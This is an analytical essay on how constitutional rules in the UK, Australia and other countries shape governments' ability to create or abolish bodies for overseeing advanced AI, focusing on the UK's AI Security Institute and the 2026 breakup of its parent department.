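# How easily different constitutional systems can reorganize government for advanced AI

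## What reorganizing a government involves and which legal steps it needs

Central governments divide their work among departments, agencies and smaller offices, and they often reorganize them. Advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, which a few companies build, gives them a new reason to do so. A government that wants to test these models before their public release, or to order a company to correct one, needs a body with the staff and authority to do it. A country's constitutional system determines who must agree to create that body. In some countries the head of government decides alone, while in others two legislative chambers and a president must all agree.

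The quickest reorganizations take days. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, announced a Ministry of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development in his annual address on 8 September 2025, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *President Tokayev Outlines Vision for Kazakhstan's Digital Future* (2025). He signed the decree on 18 September, according to The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Restructures Digital Ministry*. In July 2026 a new British prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the technology department, announced an AI Taskforce and appointed a cabinet-level minister for AI, all within about a week, according to Civil Service World's *What does a century of MoG changes tell us about Burnham's approach*.

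A department, called a ministry in many countries, is a main unit of central government headed by a minister or secretary. The executive can set up a non-statutory office inside a department by its own decision, and can rename, move or close it the same way. A statutory body is based on an act of the legislature that sets out its duties, so only another act can abolish it. A machinery-of-government change is the creation, merger, renaming or abolition of a department or agency, or the transfer of its functions.

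Most reorganization moves responsibilities between existing ministries. *The Political Dynamics of Portfolio Design in European Democracies* (Sieberer, Meyer and colleagues, 2021) cites a count of 38 reforms in Germany between 1957 and 2015, which affected 147 ministries. Six of those ministries were new, thirteen disappeared, and the other 128 only gained or lost responsibilities. Even new ministries tend to be assembled from parts of existing ones. In 2023, for example, Estonia created a Climate Ministry by renaming its environment ministry and adding policy areas from elsewhere. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, examines this case in *Building Centre of Government Capabilities to Steer and Deliver Complex Priorities*.

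### Four legal routes and who can block them

Political scientists compare such procedures by counting veto players. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) defines these as individual or collective decision-makers who must agree before the status quo can change. Some are institutions named in the constitution, such as a legislative chamber or a president. Others are political parties, since each partner in a stable governing coalition has to agree to a change even if the law does not require it. The status quo is harder to change when there are more veto players and when their preferences are further apart.

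The easiest route is an executive decision, often a decree. Monica Pfeffer, a former Australian official who studies these changes, notes that prime ministers in the United Kingdom and Australia can restructure departments without consulting the cabinet or facing parliamentary scrutiny, as long as no legislation has to change. The prime minister is then the only person who can formally block the change. In a coalition, more people can block it. Ireland's 2025 government programme, which the OECD quotes, promised to reconfigure departments "as agreed by the party leaders".

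One step up is an order that stands unless the legislature objects. The British *Ministers of the Crown Act 1975* lets the government move functions from one minister to another by Order in Council, a formal order that the monarch makes on ministers' advice. The government must lay the order before Parliament, and either House can annul it. To abolish a department under the same act, both Houses must first request the order in a formal address. American presidents had a comparable power for much of the period from 1932 to 1984. They sent Congress reorganization plans for rearranging agencies, and under most versions of the law a plan took effect unless one or both houses rejected it. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Reorganization Authority* (2025) observes that this placed the burden of action on a plan's opponents. A distracted or divided Congress therefore helped the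 president.

The US Supreme Court held that device, the legislative veto, unconstitutional in 1983 in *INS v. Chadha*, an immigration case. Congress rewrote the reorganization law in 1984 so that a plan needed approval from both houses and the president's signature. The authority expired the same year, and no president used the new version.

An ordinary statute puts the burden on supporters of a reorganization, because the existing arrangement stays in place if the legislature does not act. The veto players are the chambers of the legislature and, in many presidential systems, a president who can refuse to sign. Tsebelis contrasts Greece, where a single parliament passes a law, with the United States, where the House, the Senate and the president must all agree unless two thirds of each chamber override the president. Even governments that can reorganize freely by their own decision need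 a statute for some changes. The Australian Department of Finance's *What is a Machinery of Government Change?* warns officials that they may need legislation to create or abolish an entity, or to give new functions to one that an existing act established.

How much harder it is to pass a statute than to issue a decree depends a good deal on party politics. Tsebelis argues that a veto player whose preferences lie among those of the others adds no obstacle, so one disciplined party that controls every institution counts as a single veto player. For a British-style government with a secure majority, the main difficulty with a statute is the time it takes. A statute can even be easier than a decree. When President François Mitterrand shared power with a right-wing parliamentary majority in France, the majority tried to act through government ordinances, but these needed his signature and he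 refused to sign. It then passed the same measures through parliament as ordinary bills, which he could not veto.

A constitutional amendment is the most demanding route, and a government needs one only where the constitution fixes the body being reorganized or gives the power to someone else, such as a state government. Amendments usually require more than a simple majority. In the United States, an amendment normally needs the approval of two thirds of each house of Congress and three quarters of the states, so a little over a third of either house can block a proposal before it reaches the states.

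### Why the type of government does not settle the route

In a parliamentary system, the government needs the legislature's confidence to stay in office. The Westminster variant, named after the British Parliament, usually has a single governing party with a majority, and therefore only one partisan veto player, while a coalition would have several.

In a presidential system, voters elect the president for a fixed term, and the legislature cannot remove him or her over a political disagreement. The president is normally both head of state and head of the executive. The OECD notes in *Constitutions in OECD Countries* that such a system does not guarantee the president a legislative majority.

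Semi-presidential government combines a popularly elected, fixed-term president with a prime minister and cabinet who answer to parliament. France is the best-known example. When the president and the parliamentary majority come from opposing camps, the president and prime minister can obstruct each other, as Mitterrand's refusal showed.

These labels are a poor guide to who may create a ministry. *Beyond Presidentialism and Parliamentarism* (Cheibub, Elkins and Ginsburg, 2013) examined 401 constitutions to see whether the label predicted six other features of the relationship between executive and legislature, including decree powers, vetoes and control over cabinet appointments. The label predicted them less well than the region or period in which a constitution was written. The power to create ministries was not one of the six, so this evidence is indirect, but there is little reason to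 expect the label to predict that power any better.

Sieberer and colleagues recorded 339 changes in the division of responsibilities among ministries and ministers in nine Western European countries, covering the 1970s to 2015 for most countries. Austria and France both elect their presidents directly, so both are semi-presidential by the definition above, but Austria redesigns its ministries by law and France does so by decree. The other seven countries are parliamentary, and they also differ from one another in how they redesign ministries.

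| Country | Instrument for redesigning ministries | Average days between changes |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | Law | 851 |
| Spain | Royal decree | 699 |
| Denmark | Royal decree | 671 |
| Germany | Organizational decree | 610 |
| Norway | Royal decree | 543 |
| Sweden | Royal decree | 365 |
| Italy | Law | 297 |
| Netherlands | Royal decree | 211 |
| France | Presidential decree | 173 |

Austria and Italy both require a law to reorganize government, yet Italy reorganized almost three times as often as Austria and more often than most of the countries that use decrees. This may be partly because Italian governments can issue decrees with the force of law and seek parliament's approval afterwards. Sieberer and colleagues conclude that the differences in how often countries reorganize do not seem to follow the legal rule.

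Their statistics suggest that the law matters a little more than that. Their fullest model implies that a legal requirement cuts the likelihood of a new reform by about three quarters one month after the last one and by under a third after a year, with no effect left after a little over two years. I would not rely on these numbers, because two of the simpler models show no effect and the evidence comes from only two countries. But they fit the idea that a statute delays a reorganization more than it prevents one. The data also cover only ministries and ministerial posts, so they don't show how often governments create regulators with powers over private companies, which is the harder case for AI.

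### What a new body can do without a law

To oversee AI, a government needs expert staff, money, access to the models, and legal authority to demand information, order changes or impose penalties. An executive can often supply the staff, money and access by itself.

A government can transfer staff from other departments or hire new staff within an existing budget, but keeping transferred staff is harder than moving them. Estonia's 2023 changes moved about 700 of its 2,500 civil servants, and the OECD reports that between 5 and 10% left as a result, including some specialists whose knowledge the receiving ministry had counted on. Losses on that scale would hurt an AI testing office, which may depend on a few dozen people with scarce skills.

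Legislatures approve the money for a reorganization, but they vote on a budget every year anyway, and a department can usually pay for a small office from its existing budget. For funding, timing matters more than law. The OECD found that changes in the middle of a budget year leave new structures short of resources.

A company can agree to let government testers examine an AI model, perhaps before release, without a statute requiring it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre both started in 2023 as offices that relied on such agreements and had no statutes of their own. But a company that grants access voluntarily can also narrow, delay or end it, and the office has no legal recourse.

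Enforcement powers are different because they change what a private company must do. As the Congressional Research Service explains *Chadha*, Congress can change what people outside the legislature may or must do only by passing a bill through both houses and presenting it to the president. The ruling restrained Congress, but its reasoning applies equally against an agency that fines companies on the executive's word alone. Most constitutional democracies have some version of this principle, so a new power to inspect or penalize AI developers will normally need a statute. That statute often also partly protects the agency from the government of the day, for example by giving its head a fixed term.

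Governments can avoid the need for a new act in two ways, both limited. One is to move existing powers. The British act of 1975 defines the "functions" that an order can transfer as including powers and duties, so a minister may acquire an existing power to regulate without a new act. The order cannot create a power that no minister had before. Kazakhstan's AI ministry likewise took over the rights and obligations of the digital ministry it replaced, and the reported terms of the decree mention no new powers over AI companies. The other way is a decree with the force of law, which several constitutions allow in emergencies or when the legislature authorizes it. The OECD notes that in France, parliament must grant that authority case by case and ratify the result relatively quickly.

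### Why governments reorganize

Tom Gash's *Let's check the PM's power to reshape Whitehall* says that British prime ministers restructure departments to govern more effectively, to signal priorities to voters, and to keep ambitious colleagues happy. Some leaders in other countries have the same motives.

The policy argument for reorganizing is that which department handles a function affects the decisions made. Sieberer and colleagues give the example of energy, where an economics ministry would probably balance growth against pollution differently than an environment ministry would. AI oversight poses a similar choice, since an oversight office inside a department that promotes the technology industry works beside colleagues with other goals.

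Signalling a priority is easier. Tony Blair showed voters that aid mattered to him by creating a separate Department for International Development in 1997. Putting "artificial intelligence" in a ministry's name sends a similar signal, whatever the ministry's powers.

The distribution of posts matters most in coalitions, where splitting a ministry gives a small party a cabinet post. Legislatures sometimes limit the creation of such posts. Estonian law allows at most 15 ministers, and an order transferring functions under the British act cannot increase the number of ministerial salaries.

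Outsiders cannot easily establish which motive dominates. Sieberer and colleagues estimate that only about 1% of ministry arrangements survive a year after the governing parties change and about 6% after a new prime minister arrives, compared with 46% when the governing parties stay the same. This is evidence of a political logic, as they argue, but a new government may also have different policies, and timing alone cannot show whether it reorganized to pursue them or to reward allies. The Institute for Government's *Creating and dismantling government departments* is blunter about Britain, finding that most changes are rushed through to send a signal or reward allies and that creating a new department costs at least £15 million directly.

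Any benefits of reorganizing departments take two to three years to appear, according to the OECD, which draws on *Making and breaking Whitehall departments* (White and Dunleavy, 2010). The OECD advises governments to consider lighter arrangements first: a taskforce, a second minister inside an existing ministry, or a minister without a ministry. In 2024, for example, France appointed a junior minister for AI and digital affairs who had no separate ministry. Because AI changes so fast, a two-year wait is a serious argument for starting with a small office and leaving the departments as they are.

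## The United Kingdom: a technology department made and abolished within four years

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak set up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in February 2023. By November it contained the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), a small office that tests the most capable AI models. The department lasted about three years and five months. AISI outlasted it and moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. Sunak and his successors made these changes without first asking Parliament's permission.

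### How a prime minister changes departments

The power to create and abolish departments comes from the royal prerogative, a set of powers that the Crown holds without any act of Parliament and that ministers use in its name. The monarch appoints and dismisses ministers on the prime minister's advice, and the prime minister decides what each minister is responsible for. Often the only formality is a written statement to Parliament. As prime minister, Starmer (2025) used the statement *Machinery of Government* to move responsibility for the public sector's cyber security from the Cabinet Office to DSIT, "effective immediately".

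Ministers also need legal powers, which acts of Parliament give to particular office-holders. If each act named one department's minister, every reorganization would require changes to dozens of statutes. British law mostly avoids this through an old rule that there is only one office of Secretary of State, which several people hold at the same time. When an act gives a power to "the Secretary of State", any of them can use it, so a prime minister can move a policy from one Secretary of State to another without transferring any legal power. The *Ministers of the Crown Act 1975* reflects this rule in a section on changes in "the departments of the office of Secretary of State".

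The rule does not cover ministers who are not Secretaries of State, and the minister in charge of the Cabinet Office often is not one. Moving a power between such a minister and a Secretary of State takes a formal order. UK Parliament's *Ministers of the Crown Act 1975 Work packageable things* lists fourteen orders under the act from 2017 to 2025. Three, from 2018, 2020 and 2025, have "Digital Government" in their titles, probably for this reason. In 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, put Louise Haigh in charge of the Cabinet Office, and *Ministerial appointments July 2026* (2026) lists First Secretary of State among her titles. That makes her a Secretary of State, so she should be able to use most ministerial powers without an order.

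Orders under the 1975 act mostly update the law after a change has happened. An order can transfer functions between ministers, let two ministers share them, or replace an old title with a new one in statutes and contracts. It can also make a Secretary of State a "corporation sole", a legal person that consists of an office, so that the office can own property and sign contracts whoever holds it. *The Secretaries of State for Energy Security and Net Zero* (2023) gave DSIT's minister this status. The government made the order on 4 April, laid it before Parliament on 13 April and brought it into force on 3 May, when the department had already been running for twelve weeks. The order's schedule amends 82 older laws, beginning with the Imperial War Museum Act 1920, largely to replace one department's name with another's.

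Theresa May's new departments took longer to gain legal form. In July 2016 she set up departments for business and energy, for international trade and for leaving the European Union. The order giving them legal form, *Secretaries of State for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy, for International Trade* (2016), took effect on 9 November.

Parliament's power to annul these orders is weak because they come so late. By the time MPs see one, the ministers have been in post for weeks or months and the staff have new managers. Annulling it would leave the wrong names in statutes and contracts, but it would not bring the old department back. The House of Commons last annulled a government order of any kind in 1979.

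The act's stricter procedure for dissolving a department requires a draft order and an Address from each House. The government used it to dissolve the agriculture ministry. Tony Blair replaced the ministry with a new environment and rural affairs department in June 2001, but the ministry continued to exist in law until the *Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food (Dissolution) Order 2002* (2002) took effect on 27 March 2002, after both Houses had presented their Addresses.

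A prime minister can usually close a department without this procedure. The agriculture ministry had its own minister with separate legal powers, but most modern departments belong to a Secretary of State. Governments appear to treat closing one of these as a change within the single office of Secretary of State, which requires no Address. When Sunak created DSIT, he closed two departments, one for business and energy and the other for international trade. The 2023 order removed both from the list of departments that the parliamentary ombudsman can investigate. If the order had legally dissolved them, the government would have had to lay a draft and wait for two Addresses. Instead it made the order first and laid it before Parliament nine days later. DSIT was also a Secretary of State's department, so Burnham could close it the same way in 2026.

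### Building up DSIT and AISI, 2023 to 2025

Sunak announced DSIT on 7 February 2023. It took science and research from the business department and digital policy from the culture department. In the Institute for Government commentary *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, Dunlop calls the change unusually well considered, because it grouped related policies together and because business and scientists welcomed it. She concedes that the department at first had little influence over the rest of government.

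Creating an office to test AI was simpler still. In April 2023 Sunak announced a taskforce with £100 million to build the government's expertise in the most capable models, far more money than its American counterpart started with. It became the Frontier AI Taskforce, and its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, reported to both the prime minister and the technology secretary. In November, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, Sunak turned it into the AI Safety Institute. He needed neither an act nor a transfer order, because no minister had a legal power to test a company's model. The institute needed staff, money and the companies' consent, which the government could arrange within a few months.

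The Labour government that took office in July 2024 kept both bodies and enlarged the department. According to City AM's *‘Phenomenal waste of time’: Burnham slammed over plans to dismantle tech department*, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, moved three teams into it from the Cabinet Office: the Government Digital Service, the Central Digital and Data Office, and the Incubator for AI, which builds AI tools for the public sector. Kyle wanted one department to handle science, digital government and AI, and to speed up the use of technology across the civil service.

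The government announced that change quickly, but it was slow to produce results. *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns* (Trendall, 2026) quotes a report by the House of Commons committee that oversees DSIT. Two years after the 2024 move, the committee found that operational delays from it, together with shifting priorities, had "hamstrung delivery" of the digital plan that the government published in early 2025. The finding concerns digital services, not AI testing, and the committee does not separate the effect of the move from that of changing priorities.

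AISI's name and remit changed with even less procedure. In *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) told Parliament on 24 February 2025 that he was renaming the Safety Institute. He said it would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and that its work did not centre on freedom of speech or deciding what counts as bias. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry. Kyle maintained that the new name only reflected priorities the staff had always had. Even if that is right, he could have changed those priorities in the same way, because no statute set them.

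### The breakup of July 2026

Burnham announced the end of DSIT soon after he became prime minister in July 2026. His new ministers were sworn in on 21 July, and the next day the government published a fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, which divided DSIT's work among three other departments. Most of the work returned to departments similar to those it had come from.

| Function | Before DSIT | In DSIT | Since July 2026 |
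|---|---|---|---|
| Science and innovation | Business department | From 2023 | Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade |
| Telecoms and online safety | Culture department | From 2023 | Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport |
| Government Digital Service | Cabinet Office | From 2024 | Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport |
| AI strategy | Business and culture departments | From 2023 | Cabinet Office |
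| AI Security Institute | Did not exist | From 2023 | Cabinet Office |

Burnham also created an Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which combines his own staff with the core of the Cabinet Office. Its new AI Taskforce is to lead the government's overall AI strategy with help from a prime ministerial adviser. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, attends cabinet but doesn't run a department. City AM reports that he works partly in the new office and partly in the enlarged business department, which took over the government's Sovereign AI Fund.

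The idea may not have been Burnham's. City AM's unnamed sources say it began inside the Cabinet Office and his team then approved it. Ben Johnson, a former DSIT adviser, told the paper that it "came from the cabinet secretary", the country's most senior civil servant, and that officials at the centre of government had resented losing the digital teams in 2024. This account is far from certain, because Johnson worked for the department that lost out and both the prime minister's office and DSIT refused to comment. If it is right, the ease of reorganizing helped both a prime minister with new priorities and officials who wanted their old responsibilities back.

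The law took longer to change, as the ministers' oaths show. The Privy Council (2026), the body through which the monarch formally acts on ministers' advice, recorded Lisa Nandy as Secretary of State for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, with the old culture title and "Science, Innovation and Technology" in brackets. Jonathan Reynolds took his oath the same day under his new business title, with the old one, "Business and Trade", in brackets. The bracketed titles are probably the offices that still existed in law. The 2023 order had made DSIT's Secretary of State a corporation sole, and such an office still exists after a prime minister announces that the department is closing. Somebody has to hold it until a further order deals with its property and contracts, and in 2016 and 2023 the orders took three to four months.

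The practical uncertainty mattered more to staff. Markson (2026) reports in *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* that on 6 August, two weeks after the announcement, ministers had still not confirmed which teams would go where. The media had published a list, but thousands of civil servants did not know whether it was accurate. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons committee, asked the three secretaries of state for answers by 21 August. UK Parliament's *Machinery of government changes* (2026) dates their letter on the subject 8 September, seven weeks after the new ministers took office. On 15 September the committee heard evidence from witnesses including the president of the Royal Society and the director of the Institute for Government. The committee could only ask questions after the fact and had no power to stop the change.

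### What such changes cost

Studies of earlier reorganizations put the direct cost of a new department at about £15 million, for things like offices, computer systems and support staff. White and Dunleavy estimated that the work left undone while people adjust could add as much as another £34 million. This second figure is less certain because nobody measures a policy official's output directly, so they had to assume how much of it is lost.

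Costs rise steeply when a merger brings together large workforces on different pay scales. Blair's creation of the Department for Work and Pensions in 2001, to run benefits and job centres, cost over £170 million, largely for this reason. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, identified at least £24.7 million in direct costs from the 2020 merger of the Foreign Office with the Department for International Development. That figure excludes the time and attention the merger took from other work.

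Dunlop warns that a restructuring can cost hundreds of millions of pounds once new computer systems, equal pay and lost productivity are included. That seems too high for abolishing DSIT. The work and pensions department employed more than 100,000 people, whereas Burnham's changes affected thousands, so tens of millions is more plausible. Either amount is small compared with the policies at stake. Restructuring also does longer-lasting harm, because senior staff spend a year or more on reporting lines and budgets, and the subject they are supposed to be following may change completely in that time.

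A department that closes early incurs these costs and has little time to recover them. Gordon Brown created the Department for Innovation, Universities and Skills in June 2007 and merged it into a new business department two years later. Science policy, which had previously been in the trade and industry department, later moved to the business and energy department and then to DSIT. The enlarged business department is the fifth department it has moved to since 2007. DSIT lasted longer than Brown's department, but not much longer than the two to three years the OECD expects to pass before any benefits appear, and the arrival of the digital teams in 2024 had partly restarted that period.

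The work and pensions department and the environment department, which replaced the agriculture ministry, have both survived every change of government since 2001. Size protects the work and pensions department, which pays benefits to millions of people through its own offices and computer systems and would be expensive and risky to split. Science and technology policy consists mainly of officials, budgets and grants that another minister can take over. Size does not explain everything, because the environment department is much smaller and has lasted just as long. But a small AI office resembles DSIT's policy teams more than it resembles the benefits system. Such an office is easy to move, which helped AISI survive the abolition of its parent department, but closing it would be almost as easy.

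### Whether to run AI policy from the centre

The government's main argument for the breakup was that AI and science affect every part of the economy and the state, so no single department should be responsible for them. Baroness Anderson, a Cabinet Office minister, told the House of Lords that the country should not treat science and technology "as an isolated issue", City AM reports. Reynolds argued that joining research with business and trade would help British inventions reach the market. According to the fact sheet, the Cabinet Office would lead on the civil service's use of AI because that work was urgent.

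For oversight, the better argument is that an institute working next to the prime minister's staff can put its evidence in front of the prime minister, who settles disputes between departments in the British system. A business minister who wants investment may disagree, for example, with a security minister who wants limits on a model. Inside DSIT, the institute depended more on a minister who was also responsible for the growth of the technology industry.

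Dunlop thinks the move will weaken coordination. DSIT could consider AI together with other new technologies, computing infrastructure and the government's digital strategy. Now the AI minister has responsibilities in two departments, and neither contains the Government Digital Service, which has absorbed the Incubator for AI. She also points out that the digital service struggled to change other departments when it belonged to the Cabinet Office, so being at the centre of government does not guarantee influence.

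On digital government, however, the Commons committee thought the Cabinet Office should have housed the government's digital centre all along, but it considered reversing the 2024 move unrealistic so late in the parliament. Burnham undid the move anyway and then sent the digital service to the culture department, which was not the committee's preference.

Before the announcement, the technology trade bodies techUK and Startup Coalition warned that abolishing DSIT would slow AISI and other programmes. One member of the Lords objected that "12 months is an eternity in AI". Dom Hallas, who runs Startup Coalition, accepted that AI policy seemed to be moving closer to the centre of government and praised Narayan's knowledge of the industry, but he expected technology to compete for ministers' attention in departments with much else to do. Onwurah also saw merit in spreading these subjects across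 government but worried that the receiving departments might lack the capacity for them.

Most of these objections apply more to science and digital services than to AI oversight. The government split science and digital services among departments but moved AISI intact, and four months later the institute was briefing the prime minister on loss of control over AI. Dunlop's objection about coordination now has some support, however. On 30 November Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. The growing risk may be reason enough for such a committee, but he would have needed one less if the July changes had already brought AI policy together.

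It is also unclear how much of AISI's influence comes from its new location. Hogarth reported to the prime minister in 2023, when the taskforce was part of DSIT. Until September 2026, Jade Leung was both the prime minister's AI adviser and AISI's chief technology officer, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She then became the institute's vice-chair and a security adviser to the AI Taskforce. Appointments like these can give an office access to the prime minister whichever department it belongs to.

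They also mix oversight with promotion. When Narayan thanked Leung, he credited her with helping to build up AISI and to establish AI Growth Zones, areas where the government encourages the building of data centres. She now advises a taskforce that is meant to unlock AI's opportunities for growth. Moving to the Cabinet Office therefore did not separate AISI from colleagues who want AI to expand faster. The move does bring the institute closer to the prime minister, who can weigh the two aims, though how well that works depends on who is prime minister.

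### What AISI has without a statute

AISI still has no act of its own and is legally part of its parent department, but this has made little difference to its everyday work. By 2025 it employed more than 100 technical staff, some of them from leading AI companies. In late 2024 it and its American counterpart tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their public release. The government signed memoranda of understanding with both companies in 2025, but neither is legally binding.

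The government has also provided funding without a statute. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says that the latest Budget provided £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. This came on top of £200 million from the previous spending review. The announcement does not break down the £500 million, so AISI's share is unclear.

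AISI has no power to compel companies. It cannot make them hand over a model or disclose an incident, and it cannot delay a release or impose a fine. Kyle's 2025 statement described the tests as work done in partnership with the companies. In his announcement of November 2026, Burnham similarly asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. One of his four principles for international agreement is that outside experts should be able to check how developers manage risks. He suggested to MPs that these experts might work inside the AI companies, which at present they could do only if the companies invited them.

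The Labour MP Liam Byrne raised this difficulty when he questioned the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 30 November. He asked whether the companies would really go along with the four principles, given that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's published report, according to his transcript of the session, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Burnham answered that he had spoken to the leading companies directly and that some people in the industry were asking for intervention. That is a reason to expect cooperation for now, but a company worried about its rivals may still prefer rules that bind everyone over a voluntary arrangement that binds only those who join.

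Existing ministerial powers do not fill the gap. The strongest is in the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which lets ministers block or undo takeovers, including those of AI companies, on security grounds. The 2023 order allowed more than one minister to use these powers, and in 2026 Burnham moved the unit that handles them from the Cabinet Office to the business department. Ministers can thus move an enforcement power between departments by order, but this power applies when somebody buys a company and gives ministers no control over what a company trains or releases.

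The institute is a non-statutory office, so it has no protection from the government either. No law fixes its remit or its directors' terms, or entitles them to publish their findings. So far, three prime ministers from two parties have kept it, and Burnham credited Sunak, a Conservative, with founding what he called "a global asset". This cross-party support is useful, but it does not bind the next government.

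### The letter of November 2026 and the missing bill

AISI used its access to the prime minister on 29 November 2026, when its directors sent him *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). They wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They called it highly uncertain how far the process would go, including whether AI could build more capable AI without human involvement, known as recursive self-improvement. They also said they believe, "though remain highly uncertain", that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, potentially causing serious harm.

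The letter was more definite about present safety methods. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes a passage in which the directors said that current techniques had significant limitations and that no reliable evidence showed they would be adequate for much more capable systems. The newspaper also attributes to the letter the view that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". In Byrne's transcript, those words are Burnham's own summary, made between two passages he read aloud, and the passages are more cautious than the summary.

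Some of the evidence came from AISI's measurements of AI hacking skills. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the institute had found that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen below five months, and the strongest models released since then were improving faster still. The shift from eight months to five raises annual growth from almost threefold to more than fivefold. If a reorganization takes two years to show benefits, task length would double nearly five times before then at the five-month rate.

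The letter changed what the head of government said in public within a day, although the office that sent it had no legal powers. Burnham read parts of it the next day to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, and asked the institute to publish it that afternoon. He announced the cabinet committee at the same session. He also promised to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, and said that AISI would publish details of proposed international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami. Circumstances helped, because Burnham was already preparing for the G20 and a cyberattack that he believed AI had assisted had just forced the work and pensions department to take services offline.

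The government's legislative response was much narrower. The only bill in the 30 November announcement, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, tightens security rules for essential services such as energy, water and health, and extends them to data centres and companies that manage other organizations' IT. They would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours and could face larger fines. As the government describes it, the bill sets no rules for training or releasing AI models and gives AISI no powers and no legal status of its own.

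Labour pledged in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. Kyle said later that year that legislation would make the voluntary testing agreements binding and turn AISI into a body at arm's length from ministers. The announcement of November 2026 would have been the natural place to mention a bill on frontier AI or AISI's status, but it mentions none, so the government had probably not introduced one by then.

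The constitution hardly explains the delay. Labour has held a large majority in the Commons since 2024, and the Lords can delay most bills but cannot block them for good. The government can pass an AI act if it is willing to give it parliamentary time and accept a dispute with the companies, whose cooperation AISI needs until then. The ease of acting without a law may even have weakened the case for one, because ministers could show voters a working institute, a taskforce and a cabinet minister without changing the companies' legal duties.

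## Australia and Canada: rearranging departments under written constitutions

Australia and Canada inherited British cabinet government, but both have written constitutions and share power with states or provinces. Neither difference has made it much harder for their prime ministers to rearrange departments. Australia's constitution gives the executive this power directly, and Canada's Parliament granted most of the same power in a very short act. Both countries have also set up AI safety institutes without legislation, but in late 2026 neither had a regulator for the companies that develop the most capable AI models.

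### How Australia redraws its departments

Section 64 of the Australian Constitution refers to the departments that "the Governor-General in Council may establish". The Governor-General represents the monarch and acts here on ministers' advice, so in practice the prime minister decides. According to the Australian Government Solicitor's *After the election* (2025), the power to establish departments includes the power to rename and abolish them.

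A British prime minister's power to rearrange departments comes from the royal prerogative, which Parliament can restrict with an ordinary act. In Australia, the equivalent power comes from the written constitution, which Parliament cannot amend without a referendum, so an ordinary act probably could not take it away.

An Administrative Arrangements Order lists the subjects each department handles and the acts its ministers administer. The Governor-General makes the order without a vote in Parliament. On 26 June 2025, the Governor-General signed an amendment that moved most disability policy from the social services portfolio to health and moved the delivery of social security payments to finance (Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, *Administrative Arrangements Order*, 2025). The amendment took effect on 1 July.

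When work moves between departments, the legal powers usually move with it. Under the Acts Interpretation Act 1901, "the Minister" in a law that gives a power means whichever minister administers that law under the current order. This generally holds even when the law names a minister or department that no longer exists. Australia therefore has little need for British-style orders that update old statutes one by one. The Public Service Commissioner can transfer staff between agencies without anyone's consent, although staff keep their old salary if it is higher. The Australian Department of Finance can transfer money that Parliament has already approved for a function.

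Australia's Parliament has capped the number of ministers at 42, including up to 12 parliamentary secretaries. The Constitution also requires each minister to administer a department, which in effect rules out a minister without a ministry, one of the light arrangements that the OECD recommends. But several ministers can administer the same department, so a prime minister can still appoint an AI minister without creating a new department.

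### The 1987 mergers

On 14 July 1987, three days after winning an election, Bob Hawke (1987) announced that he would use these powers to group the government's work into 16 large portfolios, each under a cabinet minister and most with junior ministers as well. He combined foreign affairs with trade, education with employment and training, and transport with aviation and communications. He expected to cut about 3,000 jobs without compulsory redundancies and save A$96 million a year. The new ministers took office on 24 July, and Hawke announced that the Governor-General had approved a new Administrative Arrangements Order the same day. Parliament would not receive a full statement until September.

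Accounts differ on how many departments Hawke abolished. The Canberra Times' *Department shake-up is just the beginning* gives a reduction from 28 to 18. *Hawke’s restructure plans face a hurdle*, a July 1987 newspaper report in Papers Past, gives 28 to 17, and the website Labor History starts from 27. Hawke planned 17 departments, one for each portfolio plus a separate Department of Veterans' Affairs.

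The eighteenth was probably Aboriginal Affairs. Hawke wanted a statutory commission to take over that department's work. The commission was the only new body that needed a law, and Parliament did not pass the act until 1989. Hawke had to wait more than two years for it, although he could rearrange most of the government in ten days.

The Constitution did create a legal risk. Hawke's two levels of ministers required more than one minister to administer a department, and section 64 does not say whether that is allowed. The government went ahead after the Solicitor-General, its senior legal adviser, advised that the Constitution did not prohibit the arrangement. The High Court did not confirm this until 2001. A British prime minister would not have faced that question, but it did not delay Hawke's changes.

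Public service unions could not slow him down either. One, with about 28,000 members, complained that the government had not consulted it, and another predicted higher costs and worse services. Paddy Gourley, a former senior official, remembers the change more favourably, writing that the details were known on the day of the announcement, although dividing up staff and resources took longer.

Much of the 1987 structure has lasted, whereas departments changed often before then. The number of departments has never returned to 28. A later government cut it from 18 to 14, and there were 16 in March 2025. Governments of both main parties have continued to appoint several ministers to a large department. Larger departments probably need less restructuring because a prime minister can signal a new priority by appointing another junior minister.

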